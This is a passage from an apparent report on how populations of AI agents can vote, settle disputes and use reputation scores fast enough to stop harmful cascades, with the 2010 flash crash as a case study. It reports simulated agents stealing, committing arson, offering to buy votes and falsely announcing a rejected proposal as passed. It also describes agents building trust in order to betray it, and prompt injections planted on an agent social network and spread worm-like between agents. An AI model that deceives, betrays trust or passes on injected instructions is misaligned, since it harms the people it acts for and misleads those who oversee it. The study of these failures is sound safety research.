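In the planned experiment, agents hold these sessions every 20 rounds, or sooner if 20 per cent of them ask for one. With 200 agents, 40 would have to recognise an emergency and ask for a session before one could start early. Ruan and Zhang have not reported results yet, so nobody knows how long a session takes. Their design doesn't rely on a session to stop harm, since a separate rule automatically freezes suspicious work.

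Agents can use a much simpler voting procedure. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), they propose changes every ten turns and vote on them immediately by simple majority, with the debate stage turned off. Harm that begins just after a voting session can still spread for almost ten turns before the next one.

Skipping debate may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. Ruan and Zhang cite research in which debate without fresh evidence did not, on average, move agents towards better answers, so their committee sees performance data first. If that holds more widely, a population short of time should cut discussion before it cuts evidence.

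A quorum is harder to speed up. Some agents, like the assistants in the file-sharing simulation, run only when their owners give them a task, so a vote that closes in two minutes would miss many of them. Lowering the quorum lets the few that are running decide for the rest. The owners may be absent too, so an agent can commit its owner to a decision that the owner hears about the next morning. The decision's legitimacy then depends on what the owner had authorised the agent to do.

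Waiting is also dangerous, because affected agents can vote. In the 1,000-agent example, a third of the population is affected after about 32 minutes. If those agents vote to protect the harmful behaviour, no motion to stop it can win 70 per cent, and the agents can no longer be sure of agreeing on the count either. Ruan and Zhang plan tests that would also reach this limit. The smallest adds 15 hostile agents to a population of 50 that already contains about eight, bringing the hostile share to 35 per cent, and they warn that their guarantees do not hold at that level.

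### Do agents use the votes they have?

All of this assumes that agents will vote when they should. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), five populations of ten agents each lived in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could vote to make rules, share out resources, and punish or remove one another, but only at the town hall, and a proposal needed 70 per cent approval. Four of the towns each ran on a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town.

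The ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or about six votes per proposal, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. They committed no recorded crimes and all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them, and all ten died. The agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town passed a few proposals by large majorities, but they were violent and all died within four days.

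The Gemini 3 Flash agents show why a population shouldn't be judged by its voting figures. They voted regularly, and their approval rate was within the 55 to 85 per cent range that the researchers consider healthy, yet thefts, assaults and arson kept accumulating until the end. The mixed town held the most votes but was close to gridlock, and only three of its agents survived. Two agents there committed 91 per cent of the recorded offences, and a vote to expel ought to work best when harm is that concentrated.

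Near the end, the three survivors in the mixed town planned to create a fourth agent. Two of them wrote it a welcome letter, in which they described growing from three members to four as a gain in fault tolerance, much as in the example of A, B and C. The members approved the plan, but the new agent never appeared.

The votes were mostly honest. In the Grok town alone, the agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such trades across all five towns. In the mixed town, 37 hours after the other agents had rejected a proposal, one agent announced that it had passed. This is a reason to keep the official tally where every member can check it.

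These are single runs, chosen as representative, with small populations and the makers' cheaper models. Repeated runs ended similarly, though the exact numbers varied. The runs show that a population may ignore its voting procedure, or use it constantly without restraining harm. They don't test how well voting works against a fast cascade, and an approval rate of 98 per cent doesn't establish that the agents' decisions were right, only that they usually agreed.

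### When more votes add little accuracy

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an alarm has gone off and agents vote on whether a cascade is really under way. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

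0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With 11 voters the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, and with 101 it is almost never wrong. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the evidence is misleading, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time with three voters and 25 per cent with 11.

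Independence matters just as much. Let c be the correlation between any two voters' chances of being right, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Averaging n such votes removes only as much random error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. For 101 voters with c = 0.3, this gives 101 / 31, or about 3.3. The whole electorate is then worth about three independent voters, and its majority is right a little under 80 per cent of the time, not nearly always. Adding another 900 voters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / c.

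The formula is a rule of thumb, since accuracy also depends on how the errors cluster. If all 101 agents gave the same answer on 30 per cent of questions and answered independently on the rest, c would still be 0.3, but the majority would be right 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent of cases, all the agents would give the same wrong answer.

Copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data and have the same parameters. A misleading log entry that fools one will probably fool the others. Random text generation and different instructions make their answers differ somewhat, but don't give them different knowledge. Wang and Saxena's simulated traders all sold in response to one fake headline, and they would probably also have voted the same way on whether it was true.

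Different models are not fully independent either. The 60 per cent overlap in wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite is above the third expected by chance on a question with four options. This suggests that mixing models only partly solves the problem, although the figure is not c, which depends on how often the models are wrong on the same question. When c = 1, any number of voters is equivalent to one. Ruan and Zhang expect the correlation to approach 1 when agents that check each other's work all run on one model, though they have not measured it.

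The voting in *Emergence World* only partly fits this pattern. Ten copies of Claude agreed on nearly everything and the agents in the mixed town agreed on very little, but ten copies of Gemini disagreed fairly often. Agents may also have agreed because the proposals were good.

Correlation also complicates fraud detection. *AgentCity* flags agents that rank the options too similarly, and delays a proposal if such a group could decide the result. Honest copies of one model may look the same as colluding agents, so this safeguard could delay a vote in which they are all correctly trying to stop a cascade.

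At a correlation of c = 0.3, a population that needs a fast decision can poll 11 agents instead of 101 and lose very little accuracy, because by the formula 11 voters are equivalent to 2.75 independent ones and 101 to 3.3. The loss of legitimacy is greater, because 90 members have no say unless they chose the 11 beforehand. Reducing the correlation improves accuracy more than adding voters does. If different models and separate sources of evidence brought c down to 0.1, the 101 voters would be equivalent to about nine independent ones and be right about 90 per cent of the time.

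## Why dispute rulings and reputation scores arrive late

A population can act against a harmful agent without a general vote. Someone can file a complaint against the agent, or its reputation score can fall until others stop dealing with it. Both procedures involve fewer members than a vote, but neither is likely to finish in the 23 minutes available in the 1,000-agent example.

### Claims that stand unless somebody objects

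A dispute typically starts with a claim, followed by a challenge window, evidence and a ruling, which the loser may appeal. Many blockchain services use an "optimistic" version, which accepts a claim automatically unless somebody challenges it in time. This saves a lot of work if most claims are true, because nobody has to judge the unchallenged ones.

Polymarket, where people bet on future events, settles its bets this way through UMA, an oracle (a service that reports outside facts to a blockchain). Somebody states the outcome and puts down a deposit, usually $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the market pays out. A simple sports result can settle after about 15 minutes, while UMA's reviewers can hold a difficult geopolitical claim open for as long as they need.

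An objector has to match the deposit. The first objection only leads to a new claim and a new window, but a second sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. They submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. A new round begins every second midnight (UTC) and includes only disputes at least four hours old, so a result takes between 52 and about 100 hours. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate and about 48 for the vote, or three to four days in all.

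Bridges, which move assets between blockchains, allow much more time for disputes. About once an hour, a computer posts a claim on Ethereum about the result of Arbitrum's latest transactions. Ethereum cannot verify the claim directly, so Arbitrum allows about seven days for objections, and anyone withdrawing money to Ethereum has to wait. If somebody posts a rival claim, the two sides keep dividing the computation they disagree about until one step is left, which Ethereum checks itself. The largest possible disagreement covers 2⁶⁹ steps, so 69 halvings would be enough. This can take another seven days, so a last-minute objection can extend the total wait to as long as 14 days.

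Very little of that time goes to judging disputes. Arbitrum chose seven days as the longest an attacker could keep an objection from reaching Ethereum before people intervened. *Stage 1 update*, by L2BEAT, a group that assesses such networks, lowers the recommended minimum to five days. Four of those days allow for attacks that delay messages, eight times the 12-hour upper bound that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had discussed.

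Better proof can shorten the wait. Base, a network similar to Arbitrum, cut its usual window from seven days to five on 25 June 2026, according to Base's *Overview* of the upgrade. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* also describes a one-day route for withdrawals confirmed by both secure hardware and a mathematical proof. The Block's *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade* reports that few people use this route because the proof is expensive to produce. Arbitrum's developer has been working on a similar route that would take hours, though Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* notes that members must first approve it.

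Such proofs work because they need to show only that a computer did a calculation correctly. No calculation can establish that a wholesaler really sent a notice about its new bank account. Most disputes about agents' behaviour will be more like those UMA handles, where somebody has to check what happened in the outside world.

### How long a window should be

Suppose people notice wrong claims at random, on average one hour after somebody makes them. The chance that an error survives a window of w hours is e^(−w). A 15-minute window misses 78 per cent of wrong claims, a two-hour window 14 per cent and a six-hour window 0.2 per cent. If one claim in 100 is wrong, extending the window from two hours to six catches about 1.3 more errors per 1,000 claims, but all 1,000 claims wait four hours longer, which adds about 3,000 hours of waiting for each extra error caught.

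Short dispute windows let errors through. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes a market on an Astros-Dodgers baseball game that settled wrongly, and notes that the process relies on somebody being available to object. *How Do Markets Resolve?*, also from Polymarket Guide, adds that nobody can challenge a claim once it has been accepted.

People may also stop checking claims, because someone who checks a claim and finds it correct usually earns nothing. Each member is then tempted to leave the checking to others. Economists call this the verifier's dilemma, and it is worst where errors are rare. If the average time to notice an error rose from one hour to four, 61 per cent of wrong claims would pass the two-hour window unnoticed. Arbitrum's developers have considered occasional "attention challenges" that would reward people for checking.

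Long dispute windows are expensive because everybody pays for them. One dispute on Arbitrum delays every pending withdrawal, including those nobody contests. In October 2024, its bridge held about $3.4 billion. If all the owners had wanted to withdraw and could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, an extra week would have cost them about $3.27 million.

Agents could check claims much faster than people. Johnson expects agents that follow a topic to react within seconds, which would allow windows of minutes to hours instead of days. The example windows in Johnson's design are still three hours for routine topics and six hours for sensitive ones.

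In the restaurants' marketplace, the chef could claim that a listed bank account is fraudulent, and the operator could block it unless somebody objected within 15 minutes. With a budget of 23 minutes, this would work if she noticed the fraud within eight minutes and the block took effect at once. But the thief can object too. Under Polymarket's rules, the thief could pay $750 to start a second window, bringing the total to 30 minutes, and another $750 to delay the block by more than two days while token holders voted. A thief who expects to steal more than $1,500 would still profit after paying for both.

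Arbitrum tries to prevent this by making delay expensive. It recommends a deposit of 3,600 ETH, worth about $9 million at the time, from anyone who posts a claim about its transactions. Anyone proven to have lied loses the deposit. Honest users can pool their money to raise it. A similar rule in the marketplace might deter the thief, but a small wholesaler wrongly accused of fraud might not be able to raise the deposit in time.

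The operator could also block the account first and hear objections afterwards. That would be fast enough, but the speed would come from a standing rule or from an official with the power to block accounts. The dispute ruling would only settle whether the block should stay.

### Undoing what an agent has done

A late ruling would matter less if it could reverse the harm. Reid and colleagues call the main obstacle "cross-boundary irreversibility". To undo a deal with another organisation or recover data from it, an owner needs that organisation's cooperation, a dispute process set out in a contract, or a court, and all of these work at human or legal speed.

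In one example, an owner mistakenly sets a purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 instead of $10,000, and the agent closes a deal after the owner has lowered the limit. The owner's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process, but by the time anybody rules, the seller may have shipped the goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors. Cancelling the deal then harms people who did nothing wrong. Stock exchanges have sometimes cancelled trades after a crash, but those trades had all gone through the exchanges' own systems. Data is even harder to recover, because the organisation that sent a customer's record has no control over what the recipient's agent does with it.

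Gathering evidence across organisations is also slow. Each side has its own logs, and the two agents may have used the same word differently. If the buyer's and seller's software define "authorised" differently, both owners can honestly claim that their agent behaved correctly. Reid and colleagues suggest that members agree on key terms, arbitrators and standards of evidence beforehand, and that each organisation cryptographically sign its records of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the organisation vouched for a record, but the record may still be false.

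*Resourced Authority*, by Chandra and colleagues, divides a finding of harm into a factual part and a judgment. Computer chips can certify which model ran and how much computing power it used, possibly within moments. Whether the agent's behaviour counts as harmful is a judgment that others can challenge, so that part would still need time for challenges.

### What AI arbitrators have achieved

Arbitrators have begun using language models to speed up rulings. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched what the lawyer Dominic Sinnott describes as the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitration institution. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The association and its international arm trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

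The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summary. The software then drafts a legal analysis and an award. A human arbitrator checks the reasoning, changes the draft if necessary and issues the decision. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) cites early tests by the association that suggest this process takes 20 to 25 per cent less time and costs 35 to 45 per cent less than ordinary arbitration based on documents.

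The time saving is modest because writing the award is not the only slow part. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the respondent has ten business days to answer the claim, and the parties then make three submissions at ten-day intervals. That takes about six weeks before the software drafts anything. Faster drafting would not shorten those six weeks, which give each side time to prepare its case and answer the other's.

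The association's figures cover time and cost but not accuracy. When Mondaq published its article, the association had not issued firm guidance on how closely the human arbitrator must examine a draft. If arbitrators mostly approve what they receive, the accuracy of the awards will depend largely on the software. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association plans to extend the service to other kinds of dispute but considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts. A dispute over which of several hundred agents started a cascade would probably involve complicated facts.

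A panel of only agents could work much faster. At 20 seconds per turn, the juries in *12 Angry AI Agents* would have needed less than half an hour on average. But someone would still have to assemble the records, and the accused agent's owner would still need time to reply.

### How quickly a reputation falls

A reputation score needs no hearing, which makes it look better suited to an emergency. Many systems update the score with a moving average:

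R′ = (1 − a)R + a s.

Here R is the agent's current score, s is the score for its latest job, and R′ is the new score, all between 0 and 1. The number a sets how much the latest job counts. Ruan and Zhang use this rule in *AgentCity*, where every agent starts with a score of 0.5.

Suppose that an agent has a score of 0.9, that a is 0.1, and that others refuse to deal with anyone below 0.5. The agent turns harmful and gets zero for every job from then on. Each update leaves it with nine-tenths of its previous score:

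0.90 → 0.81 → 0.73 → 0.66 → 0.59 → 0.53 → 0.48.

The sixth update excludes it. If scores update hourly, that takes six hours, but the time budget is 23 minutes. In the 1,000-agent example, the number of affected agents would have levelled off at 800 long before then.

Updating reputation scores every three or four minutes would allow six updates in the time available, but each update needs a new result to record. Customers often cannot score a job until they know how it turned out. A restaurant that pays a false account on Monday, for example, may not notice until Wednesday that its vegetables are missing. Some of the most useful scores arrive even later than dispute rulings because they depend on them. In Johnson's simulation, the strongest correction comes when a dispute overturns an entry in the knowledge base and every agent that approved it loses reputation.

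The population could give each result more weight. With a = 0.5, the harmful agent's score drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and it is excluded after one update. But one false report would exclude an honest agent just as quickly. If honest agents wrongly receive a zero on one job in 20, about 64 per cent of them will be excluded within their first 20 jobs. An attacker could also file false reports against the agents resisting a cascade. With a = 0.1, a single false report lowers a score of 0.9 by only 0.09, which gives an honest agent plenty of time to contest it but also delays the exclusion of a harmful agent.

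Johnson's score, the share of an agent's recorded outcomes that were good, also responds more slowly to bad outcomes as an agent's record grows. If an agent has nine good outcomes and one bad, its score falls below 0.5 after nine more bad ones. With 90 good outcomes and ten bad, it takes 81 more. The design reduces this effect by gradually discounting old outcomes, but the best-established agents are still the slowest to exclude.

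### What an instant score would still miss

Even a score that updated instantly would reflect only past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does next. An agent can behave well for months and then cheat once, when the most money is at stake. Reid and colleagues call this "last-mile betrayal". By the time anyone records the bad outcome, the agent already has the money, and a moving average may barely change. *AgentCity* pays agents according to their reputation, from 25 per cent below the normal rate to 25 per cent above. With a = 0.1, one betrayal would lower a score from 0.9 to 0.81 and reduce the agent's later pay by less than 4 per cent, before any other penalty.

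An agent whose score has collapsed can return under a new name. Johnson gives newcomers a starting score of 0.5, as do Ruan and Zhang. If members excluded agents below 0.5, an agent that had fallen to 0.48 would be better off starting again. Lowering the starting score below the threshold would remove this incentive, but it would also exclude every honest newcomer.

Johnson addresses this by giving newcomers the lowest voting weight, no right to review or file ordinary disputes, and a separate queue where others examine their work more closely. But agents cost almost nothing to create, and Johnson accepts that enough newcomers could together outweigh the trusted members. In *AgentCity*, a human who owns an agent also owns any agent it creates. This makes a fresh start harder if the system checks owners' identities properly, although a determined owner might register through somebody else.

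A well-regarded agent may also be hijacked. Reid and colleagues describe research that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to a separate disclosure, anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become harmful after other agents had checked it. An agent can also become harmful after earning a good reputation. If it honestly earns a score of 0.9 and is then hijacked by a malicious post, its score is still 0.9 a second later. Other agents accept its work more readily because of that score, so a good reputation may help the harm spread. In the *AgentWorm* tests, agents that researchers had stopped from running harmful commands usually still passed the instructions on. Such agents could keep clean records while helping a cascade spread.

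### The test of *Deliberative Curation*

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* shows how reputation, disputes and sanctions might work together. An agent proposes an entry for a shared knowledge base, and the system accepts it if nobody objects during a three- or six-hour window. An objection leads to an optional discussion and then a vote, with votes hidden until voting closes. If the result is unclear, an arbitrator examines whether the process was fair, and a person reviews the case if members contest the arbitrator's ruling.

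Removing an accepted entry takes more votes than accepting it did. Agents gain reputation for a successful dispute and lose it for a frivolous one. Each agent can file only a limited number of disputes in a given period. Sanctions start with a warning, then progress to slower access, loss of privileges, and finally a ban. An agent that seems broken rather than hostile goes into a time-limited quarantine instead.

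Johnson simulated the voting with 100 programmed agents, none of which ran on a language model. Some were honest, and others approved everything, malfunctioned, copied the voter with the highest reputation, or built up trust to exploit it. In each run, five agents reviewed each of 1,000 entries, half of which were good. Johnson ran each version 30 times. The table gives the average share of accepted entries that were good.

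| Decision method | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Same, without discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One curator | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

Hiding the votes helped most. When votes were visible, the share of good entries fell by more than eight percentage points in both populations, because some agents copied the most respected voter. Reputation weighting added about three points in the first population and seven in the second. Discussion made no significant difference, although the simulation represented it only as a boost to the participants' accuracy.

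An agent gains reputation in the simulation mainly by voting with the weighted majority. The simulation flips this signal 15 per cent of the time to represent mistakes, but agreement still counts for more than being right. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to catch cascades early, because an agent that recognised a new kind of attack before the others would usually lose reputation for voting against them, unless a later dispute proved it right.

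Johnson also applied the method to 1,670 notes that users of the social network X had rated in its Community Notes programme. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, it matched the programme's decision 99.5 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse than a simple majority, matching 95.0 per cent of decisions against 98.2 per cent. Reputation may therefore be most useful when a population must decide from a few early reports, though these raters were people, not AI agents, and the gain was small.

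The simulation did not test whether these mechanisms act fast enough to stop a cascade. It measured the quality of what the agents accepted, included no cascade, and left out both the objection window and arbitration. No agent broke the rules often enough to trigger a sanction, so switching sanctions off changed nothing. The paper nevertheless lists 3.3 and 6.8 per cent of honest or broken agents as wrongly sanctioned in the two populations. These percentages contradict its statement that no sanctions occurred, so they cannot be used to estimate false alarms. The results are also averages over all the agents, so they do not show how much harm the trust-building agents did once they began to abuse that trust.

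### Where slow rulings and scores still help

A penalty can deter harm even if it arrives weeks later. Ruan and Zhang require agents to put down a deposit, which they say should prevent cheating if the chance of detection, times the deposit, times the share forfeited, exceeds the gain. If the chance of detection is 80 per cent and a cheat forfeits the whole deposit, a $10,000 deposit should deter any betrayal worth less than $8,000. The deposit has to stay locked until the ruling, or the cheat can withdraw it first. The penalty also has to reach a person or company, since many agents will not remember it. A deposit does little to deter an outsider who hijacks somebody else's agent, although it gives the owner a reason to protect the agent.

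Reputation can also determine in advance what an agent may do. A marketplace could let a new purchasing agent pay only small sums and contact only a few other agents until it has a record. These limits are in place when harm begins, so nobody has to update a score in time. Some designs also make the threshold for freezing an agent depend on its reputation. But if limits loosen as trust grows, a hijacked agent with an excellent record can do the most damage, so even trusted agents need a fixed maximum. In Chandra and colleagues' design, supporters can vote to give an agent more computing power, but they cannot raise the maximum that safety evaluators have set.

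Once the harm has stopped, arbitrators have time to hold a proper hearing and decide who should compensate the restaurants, whether an honest wholesaler lost its account by mistake, and which agents should be allowed back. Cutting arbitration time by 20 to 25 per cent would help here, because victims are waiting for their money. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging data and instructions with their origin as they pass between agents, so that investigators can trace a false bank account back to the forged notice, but the tagging has to happen while the agents are working.

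## What the 2010 flash crash and later trading halts showed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The flash crash was a cascade among trading programs with many different owners, and it left detailed records. An automatic stop interrupted part of it within milliseconds, but the exchanges needed more than three hours to agree on which trades to cancel. Regulators spent the next few years replacing such negotiations with fixed rules, which later crises have tested.

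### The crash and the five-second pause

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and analyses the trading records of the E-mini, the futures contract in which the steep fall began. The E-mini's value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and it trades on a single exchange, run by CME Group.

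At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The target would be 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 5,400 after a minute in which 60,000 were.

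High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth, so volume rose even though few of the contracts reached anyone who wanted to keep them. The 9 per cent rule, which makes sense if heavy trading means that there are many buyers, turned this higher volume into faster selling.

The fast traders could not hold all the contracts for sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, or 8 per cent of the amount for sale. They also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. A program could therefore help to cause a crash without malfunctioning or behaving unusually.

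By 2:45:28 p.m. buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The E-mini had fallen 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in the last half second, and the final six of those points took five milliseconds.

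Those six points came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next order. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that CME's software pauses trading when such a chain of waiting stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six points.

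During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. An auction then set a new price, as at the start of each day, and normal trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. CME had chosen the six points, the five seconds and the auction beforehand, so nobody had to decide during the crash when to pause trading or how to restart it.

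### How much the pause achieved

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, saying it gave traders time to place new orders. Eric Noll, an executive at the rival exchange company Nasdaq, was also impressed, and told the US Senate that the pause was in effect a market-wide halt because CME handled nearly all trading in S&P futures (Noll, 2010). An advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, was concerned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

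The timing supports CME, but the price had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived even without the pause. The mutual fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and, according to the preliminary findings, finished at about 2:51. It must have sold the other 40,000 or so in roughly six minutes, while the price was rising. The market absorbed more of its selling after the pause than before, in less than half the time, so the recovery depended on buyers coming back rather than on the seller stopping.

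The stock exchanges had no equivalent pause, and CME Group points out that shares kept falling after the futures had stopped. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reached its low at 2:47, down 9.16 per cent from the previous day. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, describes a share that opened above $40, traded at one point for a penny and closed above $40. The penny price was a "stub quote", which a dealer posts only to meet an obligation to quote a price and never expects anyone to accept. Schapiro noted that a person would probably have prevented such a sale.

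Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Nasdaq later cancelled 3,549 trades from before 2:47 and 6,919 from after it, according to *Testimony of Eric Noll* (Noll, 2010). About two-thirds of these cancelled trades therefore happened when the wider market was already recovering. The pause may have ended the fall in futures, but it came too late and in the wrong market for many people selling shares.

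Some exchanges had their own safeguards, which may have made the crash worse. When a share's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in it so that staff could look for buyers. Critics told the regulators that this sent sell orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers and softened the fall. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, because they believed its systems were responding too slowly. The preliminary findings did not settle what effect either measure had, but they show how a stop at one exchange can move harmful activity to another.

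The causes are also still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues list several competing accounts. One group of researchers found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash, while another argues that the usual link between futures and share prices broke down. The data company Nanex argues that the mutual fund company never placed orders meant to execute at once, but other researchers found that half its orders were of that kind. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with fake sell orders.

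The regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their final account of the crash. CME's software could act without one because it responded to how the waiting orders would move the price, regardless of who had placed them. A procedure that had to identify who was responsible first would not have acted before the market closed.

### Three hours to choose a number

The crash put very fast and very slow processes side by side:

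| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq's computers handle an order | 0.3 milliseconds on average |
| Final six points of the E-mini's fall | 5 milliseconds |
| CME's pause | 5 seconds |
| Steepest part of the fall in futures | 4.5 minutes |
| First call among all the exchanges | 31 minutes after the pause |
| Announcement of which trades to cancel | 3 hours 18 minutes after the pause |
| First rule for pausing single shares | 5 weeks after the crash |
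| Fixed rules for cancelling trades | 4 months after the crash |
| Price bands for single shares | Almost 3 years after the crash |

Most of the delay came after detection. Nasdaq's monitoring system began issuing alerts at 2:23, about 22 minutes before the pause, and staff began looking into them. According to Noll's testimony, Nasdaq's staff then spoke to NYSE Arca at 2:48, opened an internal call at 3:00 and brought in the other exchanges at 3:16. At about 4:00 the exchanges agreed to review trades made between 2:40 and 3:00.

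The exchanges still had to decide how far a price must be from the last price at 2:40 before they cancelled the trade. After long debate they settled on more than 60 per cent, which Nasdaq announced at 6:03. Its staff went on reviewing trades until after midnight. BATS, another exchange, later told the SEC that choosing the percentage had caused the delay. In all, the exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010).

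The exchanges already had rules for this, revised only the previous autumn. The rules set thresholds of between 3 and 10 per cent in normal trading hours, depending on the share price and the number of shares involved, but exchanges could choose a higher figure. In its order approving new rules, the SEC (2010) criticised the choice of 60 per cent because traders could not see how the exchanges had reached it, and said it had added to the confusion.

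Any threshold treats some similar cases differently. Suppose a share last sold for $40 before the crash. Somebody who sold at $15.90 would have got the share back, while somebody who sold at $16.10 would have lost $23.90. The 60 per cent threshold looked arbitrary because the exchanges chose it afterwards, when every trade already had a winner and a loser.

Cancelling trades could also hurt people who had helped to stop the fall. In another hypothetical case, a trader buys 100 of these shares at $10 and sells them at $25 as the price recovers. The exchanges cancel the purchase, which was 75 per cent below the old price, but not the sale, which was only 37.5 per cent below. The trader now owes 100 shares and has to buy them at $40, for a loss of $1,500. Several firms warned the SEC about this risk. Traders who are unsure whether their purchases will stand may stay out of a falling market when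 buyers are needed.

### Fixed rules for cancelling trades

The new rules took away most of the exchanges' discretion over which trades to cancel. When trading in a single stock has been paused, exchanges cancel trades that differ from the price that set off the pause by at least a set percentage. The threshold is 10 per cent if that price is $25 or less, 5 per cent if it is above $25 and up to $50, and 3 per cent if it is higher. In events involving 5 to 19 stocks without such a pause, the threshold is 10 per cent, and for 20 or more it is 30 per cent. When it announced the proposals in June, the SEC (2010) argued that traders could manage their risks better if they knew beforehand which trades would stand.

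In the largest events, exchanges could still choose the period to review and the price to measure from, and two commenters feared that this discretion could bring back the confusion. Another said a trader could exploit the fixed numbers by causing a bad trade in one more stock, which would raise the threshold for the whole event from 10 to 30 per cent. Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, so that nobody would be left with half of a deal.

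Others thought it better to block such trades in the first place, and Nasdaq's figures support them. During the crash, its limits on individual orders prevented about 4.3 million shares from being traded at extreme prices, which left no dispute over whether to cancel those trades. That is about three times the 1.4 million shares in the trades it later cancelled.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

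The first new automatic stop took effect in June 2010. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC (2010) extended the rule to the shares of about 1,000 large companies and to some exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. But a pause begins only after somebody has traded at a bad price, and one mistaken trade can trigger it. Erroneous trades in the Washington Post's shares caused the first pause within days of the rule taking effect in June.

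Price bands, which began to replace these pauses in April 2013, prevent the bad trade itself. Software calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below it. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Because of the 15-second wait, trading stops for a lasting shortage of buyers but not for a brief error.

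Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. The Dow fell 9.16 per cent in the crash, and by that time of day even a 10 per cent fall would not have caused a halt. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is already late in the afternoon. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The 2010 crash would have crossed the 7 per cent threshold.

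### August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015 prices plunged at the opening after a sell-off in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent, too little for a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds.

Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds. When many of those shares had not opened or were paused, nobody could be sure what the fund was worth, so traders stayed away and the fund's price fell further. Each pause may have been reasonable for the security it applied to, but together the pauses made other securities harder to price. Trading often resumed before enough buyers had returned, which led to another pause. The exchanges later changed the restart procedure so that a share's home exchange must find a workable price by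 auction, within limits that widen step by step, before trading resumes elsewhere.

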